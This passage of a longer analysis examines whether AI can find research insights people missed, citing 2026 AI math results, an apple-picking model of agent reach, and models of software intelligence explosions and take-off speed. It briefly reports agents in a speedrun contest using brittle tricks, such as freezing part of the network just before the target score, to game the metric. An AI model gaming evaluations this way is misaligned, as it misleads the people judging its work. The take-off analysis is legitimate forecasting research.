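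OpenAI's October release also included a way to multiply very long whole numbers in slightly fewer than n log n steps, where n is the number of digits. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven first reached n log n in 2019, when people believed it was the fewest steps possible, according to Communications of the ACM. Their method was impractical too, since the estimates in *integer multiplication in nlogn time* (2019) apply only once n exceeds 2 to the power of 1,729¹², a number with about 10³⁸ digits.

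Later that month an OpenAI model found a new algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for many variables so that a long list of conditions all hold. Researchers had long assumed that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables, and had drawn conclusions about many other problems from this assumption. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the new algorithm needs less than exponential time, and a version verified in Lean is enough to refute the assumption.

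These cases matter for the skeptics' argument because most experts believed that no better method existed, so few of them spent years looking for one. The field's long history therefore includes much less searching than it seems to.

### Famous conjectures

At the beginning of 2026, AI's record in research mathematics was modest. The mathematician Terence Tao said early in the year that AI was solving the easiest open problems. In January another mathematician, Daniel Litt, judged the models to be at about the level of a contest problem. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* points out that this view was out of date by May.

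That month an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*, people had believed for decades that no arrangement could have many more such pairs than a square grid, and that the maximum number of pairs grows barely faster than n. The model constructed arrangements in which the number grows at least as fast as n^(1+δ) for some fixed δ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

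The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who reviewed the model's work, has a plausible explanation of why people missed this result. Most people who worked on the conjecture shared Erdős's belief that it was true and tried to prove it, as Marcus relates in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*. The model kept applying known techniques in a direction that a person might have thought a waste of time. The discovery also didn't depend on one unusual run. A different model, GPT-5.5 Pro, reproduced the result on its own in eight attempts, according to a study described in Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică*.

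By July 2026, people using Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, is that if a polynomial map scales volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to be found by brute force.

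In August OpenAI announced ten more results from the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. They include better limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space and the first proof that non-sofic groups, a type of infinite symmetry group, exist. The model's work on all ten would have cost about $2,000 at customer prices, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. That figure excludes failed attempts. In Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI's Noam Brown says the company tried other major problems without success, though it didn't spend much on each.

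The October release gives a better idea of the success rate. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published solutions to 372 of them, or 9 percent. Zvi reports that these include 90 of the top 500 problems in one ranking by importance. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that the company did not disclose which problems the model failed to solve, so outsiders can't tell what the failures have in common.

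One of the October results was major progress on the Riemann hypothesis, which says that a function closely tied to the prime numbers equals zero only at certain places. Earlier work had ruled out other zeros in a region that gets ever thinner, and the model ruled them out in an entire strip. A proof of the full hypothesis followed in November, again with the help of AI. Byrnes had used the hypothesis to argue that a problem can defeat many clever people and still have a solution. That claim now looks right, though it doesn't settle whether intelligence has a simple core.

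*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer djbinder, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and finds that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. The recent annualized rate is thus 16 times the old record and at least 68 times the 1992–2025 average.

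In djbinder's count, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The count therefore doesn't support the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which are often easy to check and easier to find with patience. So a widespread false belief, as in the Erdős case, explains only some of what people missed.

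### How much human work these problems had absorbed

Nobody has counted the researcher-years spent on individual conjectures, but a few totals can be roughly estimated. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, about when a quantum computer can beat an ordinary one, dates from 2009. Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, reports that some experts and graduate students organized their whole research programs around it. If an average of 3 to 15 people worked on it full time, it had received about 50 to 250 researcher-years of work when a startup using an internal Claude model proved it in November.

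If an average of 5 to 20 people worked on the matrix exponent over 57 years, they spent roughly 300 to 1,100 researcher-years on it. Some individuals account for a surprisingly large share of such totals. OpenAI's model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain equations. Dana Moshkovitz had been working on that conjecture since about 2009. Root.cz's *OpenAI publikuje 722 článků týkajících se nevyřešených matematických problémů* mentions a mathematician who had spent 24 years on another of the October problems.

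The amount of work AI put into these problems varied enormously. For the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether equations for fluid flow can break down, OpenAI used 10,000 agents, according to Quanta Magazine. If all of them worked for the full 88 hours that Hindustan Times reports, they put in 880,000 hours. That equals 440 years of full-time work for one person, at 2,000 hours a year, and is comparable to a large human search done in less than four days. The October solutions each took the equivalent of only about three hours of a public model's reasoning.

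These figures allow a rough test of the skeptics' formula, M/(N+M), under which new work's chance of success equals its share of all the work.

1. Suppose people had spent 100 researcher-years, or 200,000 hours, on a typical problem among the top 500.
2. Suppose also that an hour of the model's reasoning was worth 100 hours of a mathematician's time. Three hours then count as 300.
3. The formula gives the model a chance of 300/200,300, or **0.15 percent**.
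4. The model solved 90 of the 500, or **18 percent**, and may not have tried all of them.

The inputs are guesses, and the most important problems may have taken more than the average three hours. But even if either guess were off by a factor of ten, the formula's estimate would still be far too low. The formula fails because it treats AI as a small addition to the research people were already doing, when the model was evidently much better than people at some part of the work. Once that is true in a field, a long record of human failure is very weak evidence about AI's chances there.

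The model's advantage over human researchers differs from problem to problem. One of the August proofs started from an earlier paper by Henry Yuen. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he writes that he thinks the model used tricks that specialists in neighboring fields probably collectively knew. Breadth of knowledge would explain that case well. The Unique Games proof seems to contain something newer. According to Aaronson, earlier attempts had got stuck on the limitations of two standard codes, and the model invented a new one that avoids those limitations.

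Aaronson also thinks that people would very likely have proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture if they had had some more years. If so, AI mostly made that discovery happen sooner. In a race between AI companies, though, an idea that arrives several years early could be as valuable as one that people would never have had.

### Cheap checking

The main reason not to expect the same success in AI research is that mathematical proofs are easier to check. A computer can check a proof written in Lean quickly and exactly, so a model can try thousands of wrong arguments with almost no risk that one containing a gap will be accepted. Only 127 of the 372 solutions in OpenAI's October release came with Lean proofs, and the three papers that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error were among those without one.

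No tool checks a training method the way Lean checks a proof. Someone has to train models with the method to see whether it works, and a small success may be luck or may disappear at a larger scale. OpenAI's ten August results cost about $200 each, or around $2,200 each if the model failed as often as it did in October, while a single training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $170 million at the chip price and speed assumed earlier. Companies therefore test nearly all ideas on much smaller runs.

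Cheap checking also helps models become good at mathematics, because developers can afford to give them a lot of practice. A million attempts at inventing a training method would cost $13 million in chip time if each were as small as an average task in MLS-Bench, which tests whether new methods generalize, and $7.5 billion if each were as large as Epoch AI's rediscovery test. This could explain why the same generation of models that solved famous conjectures did so badly when asked for one good new post-training method.

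Mathematicians also told the model what to look for. According to Zvi, the October prompt included an instruction to resolve the problem even if it was open. A company can't write a comparable prompt for a decisive insight, because it doesn't know what the insight would be about or whether one exists.

This argument is strong, but it understates how hard mathematics is to evaluate. Lean can confirm that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but not that the statement means what the paper says it means, or that the result is important. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports that OpenAI's November paper on matrices contained a second discovery that the company apparently failed to notice. To prove the limit of 9/4, the model had shown that checking a list for repeats takes a number of logic gates that grows faster than the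 list. Experts had been trying to prove any result of this type since the early 1970s. One of the outside researchers who spotted it, Or Zamir, thinks it may be more important than the matrix result.

An AI company could overlook a training idea in the same way, especially if its agents produced thousands of reports a week. People would then be the bottleneck even for ideas the agents had already found and tested.

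### Algorithms that a computer can check

A good reply to the argument from easy checking is that much of algorithm design is easy to check too. The methods for matrices, Fourier transforms and 3-SAT are all algorithms, and computers verified the central claims about them. Smaller cases are becoming routine. *Sparse Matrix Multiplication Exponent 1.5 in the Low-bandwidth Model* (2026) presents an algorithm that uses many connected computers to multiply matrices that are mostly zeros. OpenAI's Codex helped with the design and the proof, and AI was then used to formalize the results in Lean.

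If a new method computes exactly the same thing as an old one, researchers can check whether it works without training a large model. They can prove that the answers match and time both methods to see which is faster. Backpropagation is a major example from the history of machine learning. Without it, a simple way to learn how each parameter affects the error is to change the parameters one at a time and run the network again after each change. For a model with a billion parameters, this takes a billion extra runs. Backpropagation gets the same information with about as much computation as three runs, a saving that anyone could have confirmed on paper.

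But most of the important ideas since then have changed what a network computes. The transformer gives different answers from an LSTM, and people learned that those answers were better by training both. Of the eight past insights examined earlier, only backpropagation and the use of graphics processors for convolutional networks do the same calculation faster. The other six, including residual connections and Muon, needed experiments.

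There may still be a good deal to find among exact methods for multiplying matrices. OpenAI's November paper gives a lower bound on the number of multiplications and divisions needed for each size of matrix, though Lean has not yet verified that part. At n = 10,000, the bound is n^2.25/2, or 500 million. Strassen's method uses about 340 times as many, so the proof leaves plenty of room for a practical improvement. But if multiplying matrices takes 90% of training time, even an instantaneous method would speed up training only tenfold, equal to about 15 months of ordinary software progress.

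## A model in which each AI generation finds only what is within its reach

AI has found many things that people missed, but its improvements to training software have mostly been small, and extra runs have tended to find the same ones. In April 2026 Cunningham and Shetty published a model that would explain both. They compare improving an algorithm to picking apples. A robot quickly strips the low branches and finds apples that people overlooked, but it can't reach the top of the tree however long it works.

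An idea counts as low-hanging if the AI agent can find it, whether or not people find it easy. In this model, people can find any idea, but they work slowly and miss low-hanging ideas as often as others. So an agent can still find something in areas where people have worked for years.

### Why a second run adds so little

In the model, the share of insights that nobody has found yet is

**λ × e^(−rH·xH − rA·xA) + (1 − λ) × e^(−rH·xH)**

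Here λ (lambda) is the share of all insights within the agent's reach. The amounts spent on people and agents are xH and xA, and rH and rA are the rates per dollar at which each finds the remaining insights. The part before the plus sign covers insights that both people and agents can find, and the part after it covers those that only people can find.

Suppose the agent can reach 60 percent of all insights (λ = 0.6), and people have done enough work that rH·xH = 1.

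1. Before the agent starts, e^(−1), or 37 percent, of the insights are still unfound. About 22 of those 37 percentage points are within the agent's reach and 15 are not.
2. A strong run, with rA·xA = 5, finds more than 99 percent of what the agent can reach. The unfound share falls to 14.9 percent.
3. A run twice as long brings it to 14.7 percent, and no amount of further running gets it any lower.

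Matching the first run would take people 91 percent as much work as they have done in the whole history of the search, and matching the second would take 1 percent. This is why two agents are not equivalent to two people. If people doubled their total effort, the unfound share would fall from 37 to 14 percent, and the same amount of work again would bring it to 5 percent.

In the skeptics' formula, M/(N+M), enough AI work makes finding a particular hidden insight almost certain. In this model, the agent's chance of finding it is λ × (1 − e^(−rA·xA)), which can never exceed λ. In the example, that chance is 60 percent whether there is one run or a million.

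A company should therefore spend on agents first and then on human researchers again. Suppose the human search so far has cost $100 million and the agent finds ideas ten times as fast per dollar. By Cunningham and Shetty's formula, after about $26 million of spending on the agent, another dollar finds more if it goes to researchers. At that point, 16 percent of the insights are still unfound. Researchers then reduce that remainder at the same proportional rate as before the agent arrived, so the agent has given the company a one-time jump without making later research faster.

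A new model with a longer reach brings another jump in discoveries. If λ rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the unfound share drops from 14.7 to 7.4 percent with no new human work, and a λ of 0.9 halves it again. A few copies of the new model might find an insight that a million copies of the previous one could not. But a competitor's new model would probably find it at around the same time.

As of March 2026, Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate an agent's reach on a well-studied optimization problem at between a week and a month of professional work. They expect reach to vary across areas of AI development. In pre-training, where a model first learns to predict text, they think most of the remaining ideas are hard to reach, because testing whether a change works at scale requires a long and expensive experiment. Better prompts and tools for existing models are much cheaper to test, so agents may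 do well there.

### When the jumps could feed each other

If agents work on AI itself, their finds help build the next generation. In the recursive version of the model, each generation finds everything within its reach, and the next generation's reach depends on how much people and agents have found in total. Growth then depends on β, the extra reach each find provides, and f(λ), the density of ideas just above the current reach. With agents working alone, growth sustains itself if f(λ) × β is greater than 1.

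Cunningham and Shetty also state the condition in terms of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that an agent completes half the time. Each doubling of the time horizon has to cause more than one doubling in the next generation. If it causes 1.2 doublings, the following generation gains 1.44, and the gains keep growing. If it causes only 0.8, the gains shrink and add up to five doublings, a 32-fold increase. So even a loop that dies out could change AI a great deal.

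The condition depends on where the agents are in the tree. They could move quickly through a dense patch of ideas and then stall at a sparse one, or move slowly for years until they reached a dense patch. Models based on returns to research usually can't represent this because they summarize progress in a single number. In the recursive version, agents can also grow taller than people and find ideas that no person could.

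The researcher-years that skeptics point to make runaway growth harder, even though agents can find things that people missed. If people have already found a share *h* of the ideas above the agents' reach, each extension of that reach brings only 1 − *h* times as many new ideas, so f(λ) × β has to exceed 1/(1 − *h*). In the worked example, people had found 63 percent, which raises the threshold from 1 to 2.7.

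Nobody has measured β or f(λ), and Cunningham and Shetty call the recursive version a proof of concept. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. That doesn't show that the condition holds, because people and extra compute also contributed to those doublings.

### Measuring reach in dollars

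The expenditure horizon also gives a way to estimate reach from data. It is the budget at which an agent and a person do equally well in METR's speedrun test. In the apple-picking model, a fast agent soon finds everything it can, which is a share λ of what was left to find. People catch up once they have found as much, so the improvement at the horizon is roughly λ.

METR's results for the nanoGPT speedrun allow a rough calculation, if training time is used as a proxy for what is left to find. The answer depends on how much people charge for a 1 percent improvement. METR put this at about $2,500 but also tried other values.

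| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8: horizon and improvement | GPT-5.5: horizon and improvement |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120, or 0.1% | $160, or 0.2% |
| $2,500 | $3,300, or 1.3% | $2,300, or 0.9% |
| $10,000 | $14,400, or 1.4% | $9,400, or 0.9% |

Raising the human price from $2,500 to $10,000 barely changes the improvement, as would be expected if the agents' reach were limited. At $1,000, people overtake the agents almost immediately, so the horizon mostly reflects the agents' cost. METR thinks its setup made the agents inefficient, since experiments accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs.

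A reach of about 1 percent is much smaller than the 60 percent in the example. It may be an underestimate, because other agents had already added some of the easy improvements to the starting recipe. On the other hand, the contest's maintainer would accept changes worth only about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. The rest included brittle tricks, such as freezing part of the network just before it reached the target score.

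The measure works only while agents run out of ideas sooner than people do. If that changed, the two curves might never cross, and there would be no horizon to report. METR notes that if this happened across all of frontier AI research, that research would count as automated under many definitions.

### Whether good ideas form a pattern

Cunningham has also described research as a search across a landscape in which each location is a possible design and its height shows how well the design works. Cunningham, in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, a draft essay, distinguishes three cases:

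- In a **random** landscape, nothing about one design helps predict another. Intelligence is useless beyond remembering what people have already tried.
- In a **rugged** landscape, a design resembles its close neighbors but reveals nothing about distant ones. A simple rule for choosing the next test does nearly as well as a brilliant researcher.
- In a **regular** landscape, a deeper pattern connects distant designs. A good enough mind can work out from past tests where to look next.

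If *N* and *M* count experiments instead of researcher-years, the skeptics' formula gives the exact chance that new experiments in a random landscape include a new best result, no matter who chooses them. In such a landscape, AI could speed up discovery only by making experiments cheaper or more numerous.

Training methods don't seem to be that random. Karpathy's autoresearch agent kept about 20 of its 700 changes, whereas 700 random trials would produce about six new bests on average even after a single earlier trial, and only about two after a hundred. But the agent's changes were mostly small adjustments to a working recipe, so they show only that similar designs perform similarly.

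A decisive insight is probably very different from any current recipe, and finding it on purpose would require results to change predictably as the recipe changes. The evidence that they do is mixed. Opus 5.5 is skilled at choosing experiments, which would be impossible if results followed no pattern it could learn. But Kimi K3's more exact optimizer constants made training slightly worse, so at least one sensible theory led to a wrong prediction.

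In *Knowledge-Creating LLMs*, Cunningham (2026) is fairly optimistic because many fields that seemed to need endless data turned out to have a simple underlying structure. Where such structure exists, more thinking can replace experiments. This matters more for AI research than for most fields, since AI reasoning costs a company far less than large training runs.

Cunningham and Shetty conjecture that agents are good at climbing the nearest hill in the landscape but worse at finding distant ones. If so, a model with a longer reach would be one that sees patterns across greater distances, and learning the right pattern could let it find many insights in quick succession.

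### Whether insights have to come one at a time

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) gives a different reason why more copies might not help. Liang divides a project into many decisions and assumes that a fixed share of them are novel, meaning that the agent can't infer the right choice from what it already knows and a person has to supply it. Human effort then grows in proportion to the size of the project. Better agents reduce the human effort per decision, but doubling the project still doubles that effort until agents can do the whole project alone.

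Liang then argues that each insight depends on understanding the one before it. If insight takes up a tenth of research time, even unlimited agents could speed up research at most tenfold, by the same bottleneck arithmetic that Brooks used. Faster thinking would still help, since an AI that thought 100 times as fast as a person could reach insights that would take the person a year in under four days.

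This argument is weakest where it moves from human effort to chains of insight. The model describes the human work of instructing and checking agents, which doesn't imply that agents can't look for insights in parallel. Liang's simulations can't settle whether they can, because they only show what follows from the model's assumptions, as the paper acknowledges.

A long series of discoveries may well have to happen in order, but a decisive insight that people have missed is only one discovery, or a few. If they have overlooked it for years, the earlier discoveries it depends on have already been made. For instance, the techniques behind the faster method for multiplying matrices had been available for decades. Thousands of agents could each try a different next step.

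Liang names conditions that would refute the framework, and the most likely is an agent that learns during a task. If 10 percent of decisions stay novel, a project with 10,000 decisions needs a person for 1,000 of them. If the novel share instead falls as 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of decisions made so far, the project needs a person for about ten. Liang writes that no current system works this way. However, TTT-Discover, which appeared two months before the paper, does learn during a task. It needs an exact score to learn from, so it may not help with vaguer questions.

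Liang also allows that agents might explore on their own in fields where computers can check the results, such as mathematics. The proofs of autumn 2026 fit that exception, but they fit much less well with the paper's prediction that AI would be excellent at exploiting existing knowledge and mediocre at extending it.

### Where the apple-picking model is too simple

The assumption of a fixed reach is only roughly right. METR describes the agents' progress in the speedrun as L-shaped, with quick gains followed by a plateau. But it also found that, for the newer models, each doubling of spending added a roughly similar gain. In the fixed-reach model, a doubling adds almost nothing once an AI has found what is within its reach.

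An agent's reach also depends on its tools. *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* quotes Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6 on a task to speed up code for chips. The model's best code ran 190 times as fast as the starting code with standard tools and 427 times as fast with experimental tools.

Ideas that seem out of reach may therefore just take more runs to find. Suppose they come in equal batches that take an agent 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 runs to find. Each tenfold increase in runs would then add another batch, so running more copies would help after all, though with rapidly diminishing returns. A company with enough chips could find ideas that would never turn up in METR's runs of up to $10,000.

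People search some parts of the tree faster than others. METR estimates that each 1 percent improvement cost about $200 of human work early in the speedrun, when contestants mostly borrowed known techniques, and $2,500 later. Since then the cost has stayed surprisingly stable while training time halved, which does match the model's assumption of steady human progress.

If people find the ideas within an agent's reach faster than other ideas, fewer remain for the agent to find. Suppose people had found the ideas within reach twice as fast as the others and had still left 37 percent of all ideas unfound. The agent could then reduce the unfound share only to 21 percent, compared with 15 percent in the original example.

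The model also assumes that finds are independent and that finding one idea never brings another within reach. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge both simplifications. Fable 5's pairs of changes, which helped only together, are an exception to the first. If each find brings half a new idea within reach on average, agents end up with twice as many finds as the model predicts. If it brings more than one, they don't stall, even without a new generation.

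### Results since April 2026

The optimizer contest fits the model quite well. Cunningham and Shetty predicted that agents starting from a poor recipe would improve it quickly but stop short of the human record. They also predicted that agents starting from a better human recipe would gain less but end up further ahead. Fable 5 followed the first pattern, stopping 126 steps short of the human claim.

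Two other runs fit the second. Opus 4.7 had access to the human records and reached 2,930 steps, an improvement of only 60. The newer Opus 4.8 started from the weaker recipe and improved it by 272 steps, but ended at 3,018. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Opus 4.7's experiment included about 10,000 training runs, while Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists only 427 experiments in three days for Opus 4.8.

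AI's mathematical abilities have also jumped between generations. Terence Tao, whom Cunningham and Shetty quote, compared AI tools to machines that can jump two meters high. They had cleared the lowest walls, meaning the easiest problems, and Tao expected the next big advance to clear a few more. By October a new OpenAI model had solved 372 of about 4,000 open problems, far more than the few Tao expected.

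The remaining 3,600 or so problems would make a good test of reach. If the same AI solved many of them with ten times the effort, it had been limited mainly by how much effort it was given. If it solved almost none and its successor solved hundreds, the apple-picking model would look much stronger.

Anthropic's acceleration is harder to explain with this model, because one-time jumps should leave the underlying pace unchanged, and the company's 1.9-fold speed-up has lasted since October 2025. METR saw no strong sign of diminishing returns, according to thezvi, although Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about recursive self-improvement, reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up. Hiring, new data or a single breakthrough might have started the speed-up but could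 not explain why it lasted.

Frequent jumps could look like a steady acceleration. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October. If a new model arrived every two months, each jump would have to add about eight weeks of progress at the company's old pace to produce a 1.9-fold speed-up. That seems a lot for agents working alone, and AI at Anthropic mainly assists people.

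Such assistance is probably the most important thing the model leaves out, as Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours to speed up a training script with help from a randomly assigned model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight. OpenAI asked 101 staff in its research organization what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its compute. Staff would be unlikely to give up so much for agents that had already found everything they could.

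In the model, assistance raises rH, the rate at which people search the whole tree, including the part that agents can't reach alone. In the worked example, the agent stalls with 14.7 percent unfound. If people then did half as much work as they had done in the entire earlier search, at their usual speed, they would bring this down to 8.9 percent. If a better assistant made them 1.8 times as fast, as in METR's pilot, the same working time would bring it down to 6.0 percent, and they would continue to search at the faster rate.

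## What found and missed insights imply for take-off speed

A fast take-off could happen without a decisive insight. If AI did all the research on AI, ordinary improvements could come faster and faster, as long as new ideas did not become harder to find too quickly.

### Why the dividing line is r = 1

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the loop with an imaginary AI that writes research papers. At first the chips can run one copy, which writes one paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two copies.

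If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, the two copies need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four copies need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. But if the next doubling takes only three papers, the two copies finish in a month and a half. Doublings take equal time when each needs exactly twice as many papers as the last. Progress speeds up if they need fewer than that and slows if they need more.

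The same reasoning works for any value of *r*, the returns to research:

1. Software efficiency doubles *r* times for each doubling of cumulative research. One doubling of efficiency therefore multiplies the total research needed by 2^(1/r).
2. The work needed for each new doubling grows by the same factor.
3. Meanwhile the number of AI researchers doubles, because each one needs half as much computation.
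4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or **2^(1/r − 1)**, times as long as the one before.

This factor is 1.35 when *r* is 0.7 and 0.85 when *r* is 1.3. In the table, the first doubling takes a month, as in one of Eth and Davidson's examples. One unit of work is what the starting workforce does in that month.

| Doubling | AI workforce | Work needed if r = 0.7 | Time | Work needed if r = 1.3 | Time |
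|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 30 days | 1 | 30 days |
| Second | 2 | 2.7 | 41 days | 1.7 | 26 days |
| Third | 4 | 7.2 | 55 days | 2.9 | 22 days |
| Fourth | 8 | 19.5 | 74 days | 4.9 | 19 days |

Neither version includes a single large insight, yet even the slowing one reaches five doublings, a 32-fold gain, in about 300 days. The accelerating one takes 113 days. Eth and Davidson think a gain of that size is perhaps similar to today's yearly growth in AI capacity from software and hardware together.

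If *r* stayed at 1.3, software would become infinitely efficient after about 206 days. That can't happen, so *r* must fall below 1 at some point. Nobody knows how much AI would improve before then.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. The best data Eth and Davidson found are for image recognition, where Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for related fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

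These figures leave out improvements made after the first stage of training and only partly capture new abilities. Eth and Davidson think each omission could mean the true *r* is up to twice as high. But the estimates come from a period when researchers had more computing power every year, and part of the progress may have depended on that. With the number of chips fixed, Eth and Davidson's best guess for *r* is 0.5 to 2.

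Chan and colleagues rely on a later analysis with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The 90 percent ranges begin at 0.73, 0.38 and 1.07. The first two ranges extend below 1, so in those areas the data are compatible with a loop that slows down.

Anyone who uses historical estimates of *r* is partly assuming that ideas as large as the transformer will keep turning up. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the transformer accounted for 72 percent of the gain in language models between 2012 and 2023. If no such idea remains and the same effort brings only the other 28 percent, an *r* of 1.4 falls to about 0.4. This probably overstates the drop, because the reconstruction left out better data and later stages of training.

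### How much progress could fit into a year

Davidson and Tom Houlden simulated the loop in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start with AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast.

That is 900 times as much thinking, but they expect a much smaller speedup, because the copies would duplicate each other's work and share a fixed number of chips. In one of their calculations, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress 2.8-fold (30^0.3), and thinking 30 times as fast speeds it up another 5.5-fold (30^0.5), for a total of 15-fold. To be cautious, they use a median speedup of eightfold, with a range from twofold to 32-fold.

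Their median for *r* is 1.2. They start with the estimate of 1.4 for image recognition and raise it to 4 to allow for new abilities and later stages of training. They then lower it to 1.7 because the number of chips is fixed, and to 1.2 because researchers will have used up more of the easy ideas by the time AI takes over. With so many adjustments, the result is little more than an informed guess, and their range runs from 0.4 to 3.6.

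They also need to estimate a ceiling on software efficiency. They assume that training the first such AI takes 10²⁸ operations, compared with about 10²⁴ for everything a person learns in a lifetime. Matching human learning would therefore make training 10,000 times more efficient. Allowing for uncertainty and for better methods than the brain's, they put the ceiling between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times the starting efficiency.

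The simulation gives roughly these chances:

| Progress at the 2020–2024 pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 60% | 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 20% | 10% |

Much of this comes from the initial speedup. If software progress became eight times as fast and then stopped accelerating, a year would bring eight years of software progress. Davidson and Houlden would count this as four years of AI progress, since they attribute half of recent progress to software and half to compute. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a similar calculation from the Alignment Forum, in which an *r* of 0.7 still brings 3.5 years of progress in the first year after full automation. Progress could therefore look explosive for a while even if the feedback loop is slowing down.

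How sharply the pace changes also depends on *p*, the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of AI researchers doubles. Each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. The first table in this section sets *p* at 1, but Davidson and Houlden's median is 0.3, because of duplicated work and limited compute. With an *r* of 1.3, each doubling takes 95 percent as long as the last if *p* is 0.3, compared with 85 percent if *p* is 1.

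This makes a big difference to Chan and colleagues' example, in which progress becomes ten times as fast within a year and a half. They ignore limits on compute, and their figures imply a *p* of 1.4. With the same *r* and a *p* of 0.3, the tenfold acceleration would take about six years. Neither estimate includes an initial speedup from automation. The value of *p* seems to matter about as much as the value of *r*, though it gets much less attention.

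Davidson and Houlden conclude that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as before and could be more than 10 times as fast, but not 30 times without a major paradigm shift. They equate a year of recent progress with a tenfold gain in effective compute, so fitting 30 years of progress into one year would need a gain of 10³⁰, far above their ceiling.

A missed insight could be that paradigm shift, but only if it improved AI in ways that more compute can't. A large saving in compute would not be enough, since even a thousandfold saving is worth only three years of progress on Davidson and Houlden's scale. Byrnes thinks language models lack something essential, so his simple core of intelligence might qualify, if it exists. Davidson and Houlden don't model such a shift, or the opposite possibility that current methods stop improving soon after AI takes over the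 research.

### Experiments, training runs and data

The most serious doubt about these models is whether extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, a question Whitfill and Wu studied in 2025. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Better software alone wouldn't remove this limit, because it makes experiments and training runs more efficient to the same degree.

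The gain from extra thinking depends heavily on how thinking and compute combine. In Davidson and Houlden's formula, a hundredfold increase in thinking with the same compute gives ten times as much research input (100^0.5). If research input is instead the harmonic mean of thinking and compute, each starting at 1, the same increase raises it from 1 to only 1.98, or 2/(1/100 + 1/1). Even unlimited thinking would not raise it above 2.

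People who doubt this limit is so strict argue that small experiments can often replace large ones. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs with less than a thousandth of its compute. AIs doing research could also catch bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. In interviews for the AI 2027 forecast, researchers guessed that a tenfold cut in their compute would slow them by only 40 percent.

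Chan and colleagues consider the question unsettled. The answer may also depend on the size of the insight. Since the transformer's advantage grew with scale, a shortage of compute would probably hinder the search for a decisive insight more than the search for small ones.

Training time could also slow progress, since the largest runs can take three months or more. Developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten runs. If software became 30 times as efficient, for example, they could train a model in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. Davidson and Houlden included this trade-off in a version of their simulation, and the results barely changed.

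In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) thinks the time each generation of progress takes deserves much more attention. The usual equations reach infinity on a definite date when *r* is above 1 because they treat progress as continuous. Ord divides it into generations that each bring a finite gain, so progress can reach infinity by a given date only if generations keep getting shorter without limit. If the first took 6 months and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit in a year. If none could take less than a month, at most 12 would fit.

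If each generation took a month and doubled efficiency, a year would bring a 4,096-fold gain, or more than four and a half years of ordinary software progress. If each took three months, the gain would be only 16-fold, about a year and a half of progress, unless each generation improved by more. Ord thinks it quite plausible that growth would speed up until generations could get no shorter, continue at a steady and very fast rate, and finally level off. That would still be a fast take-off, since even a constant tenfold speedup would bring a decade of progress every year.

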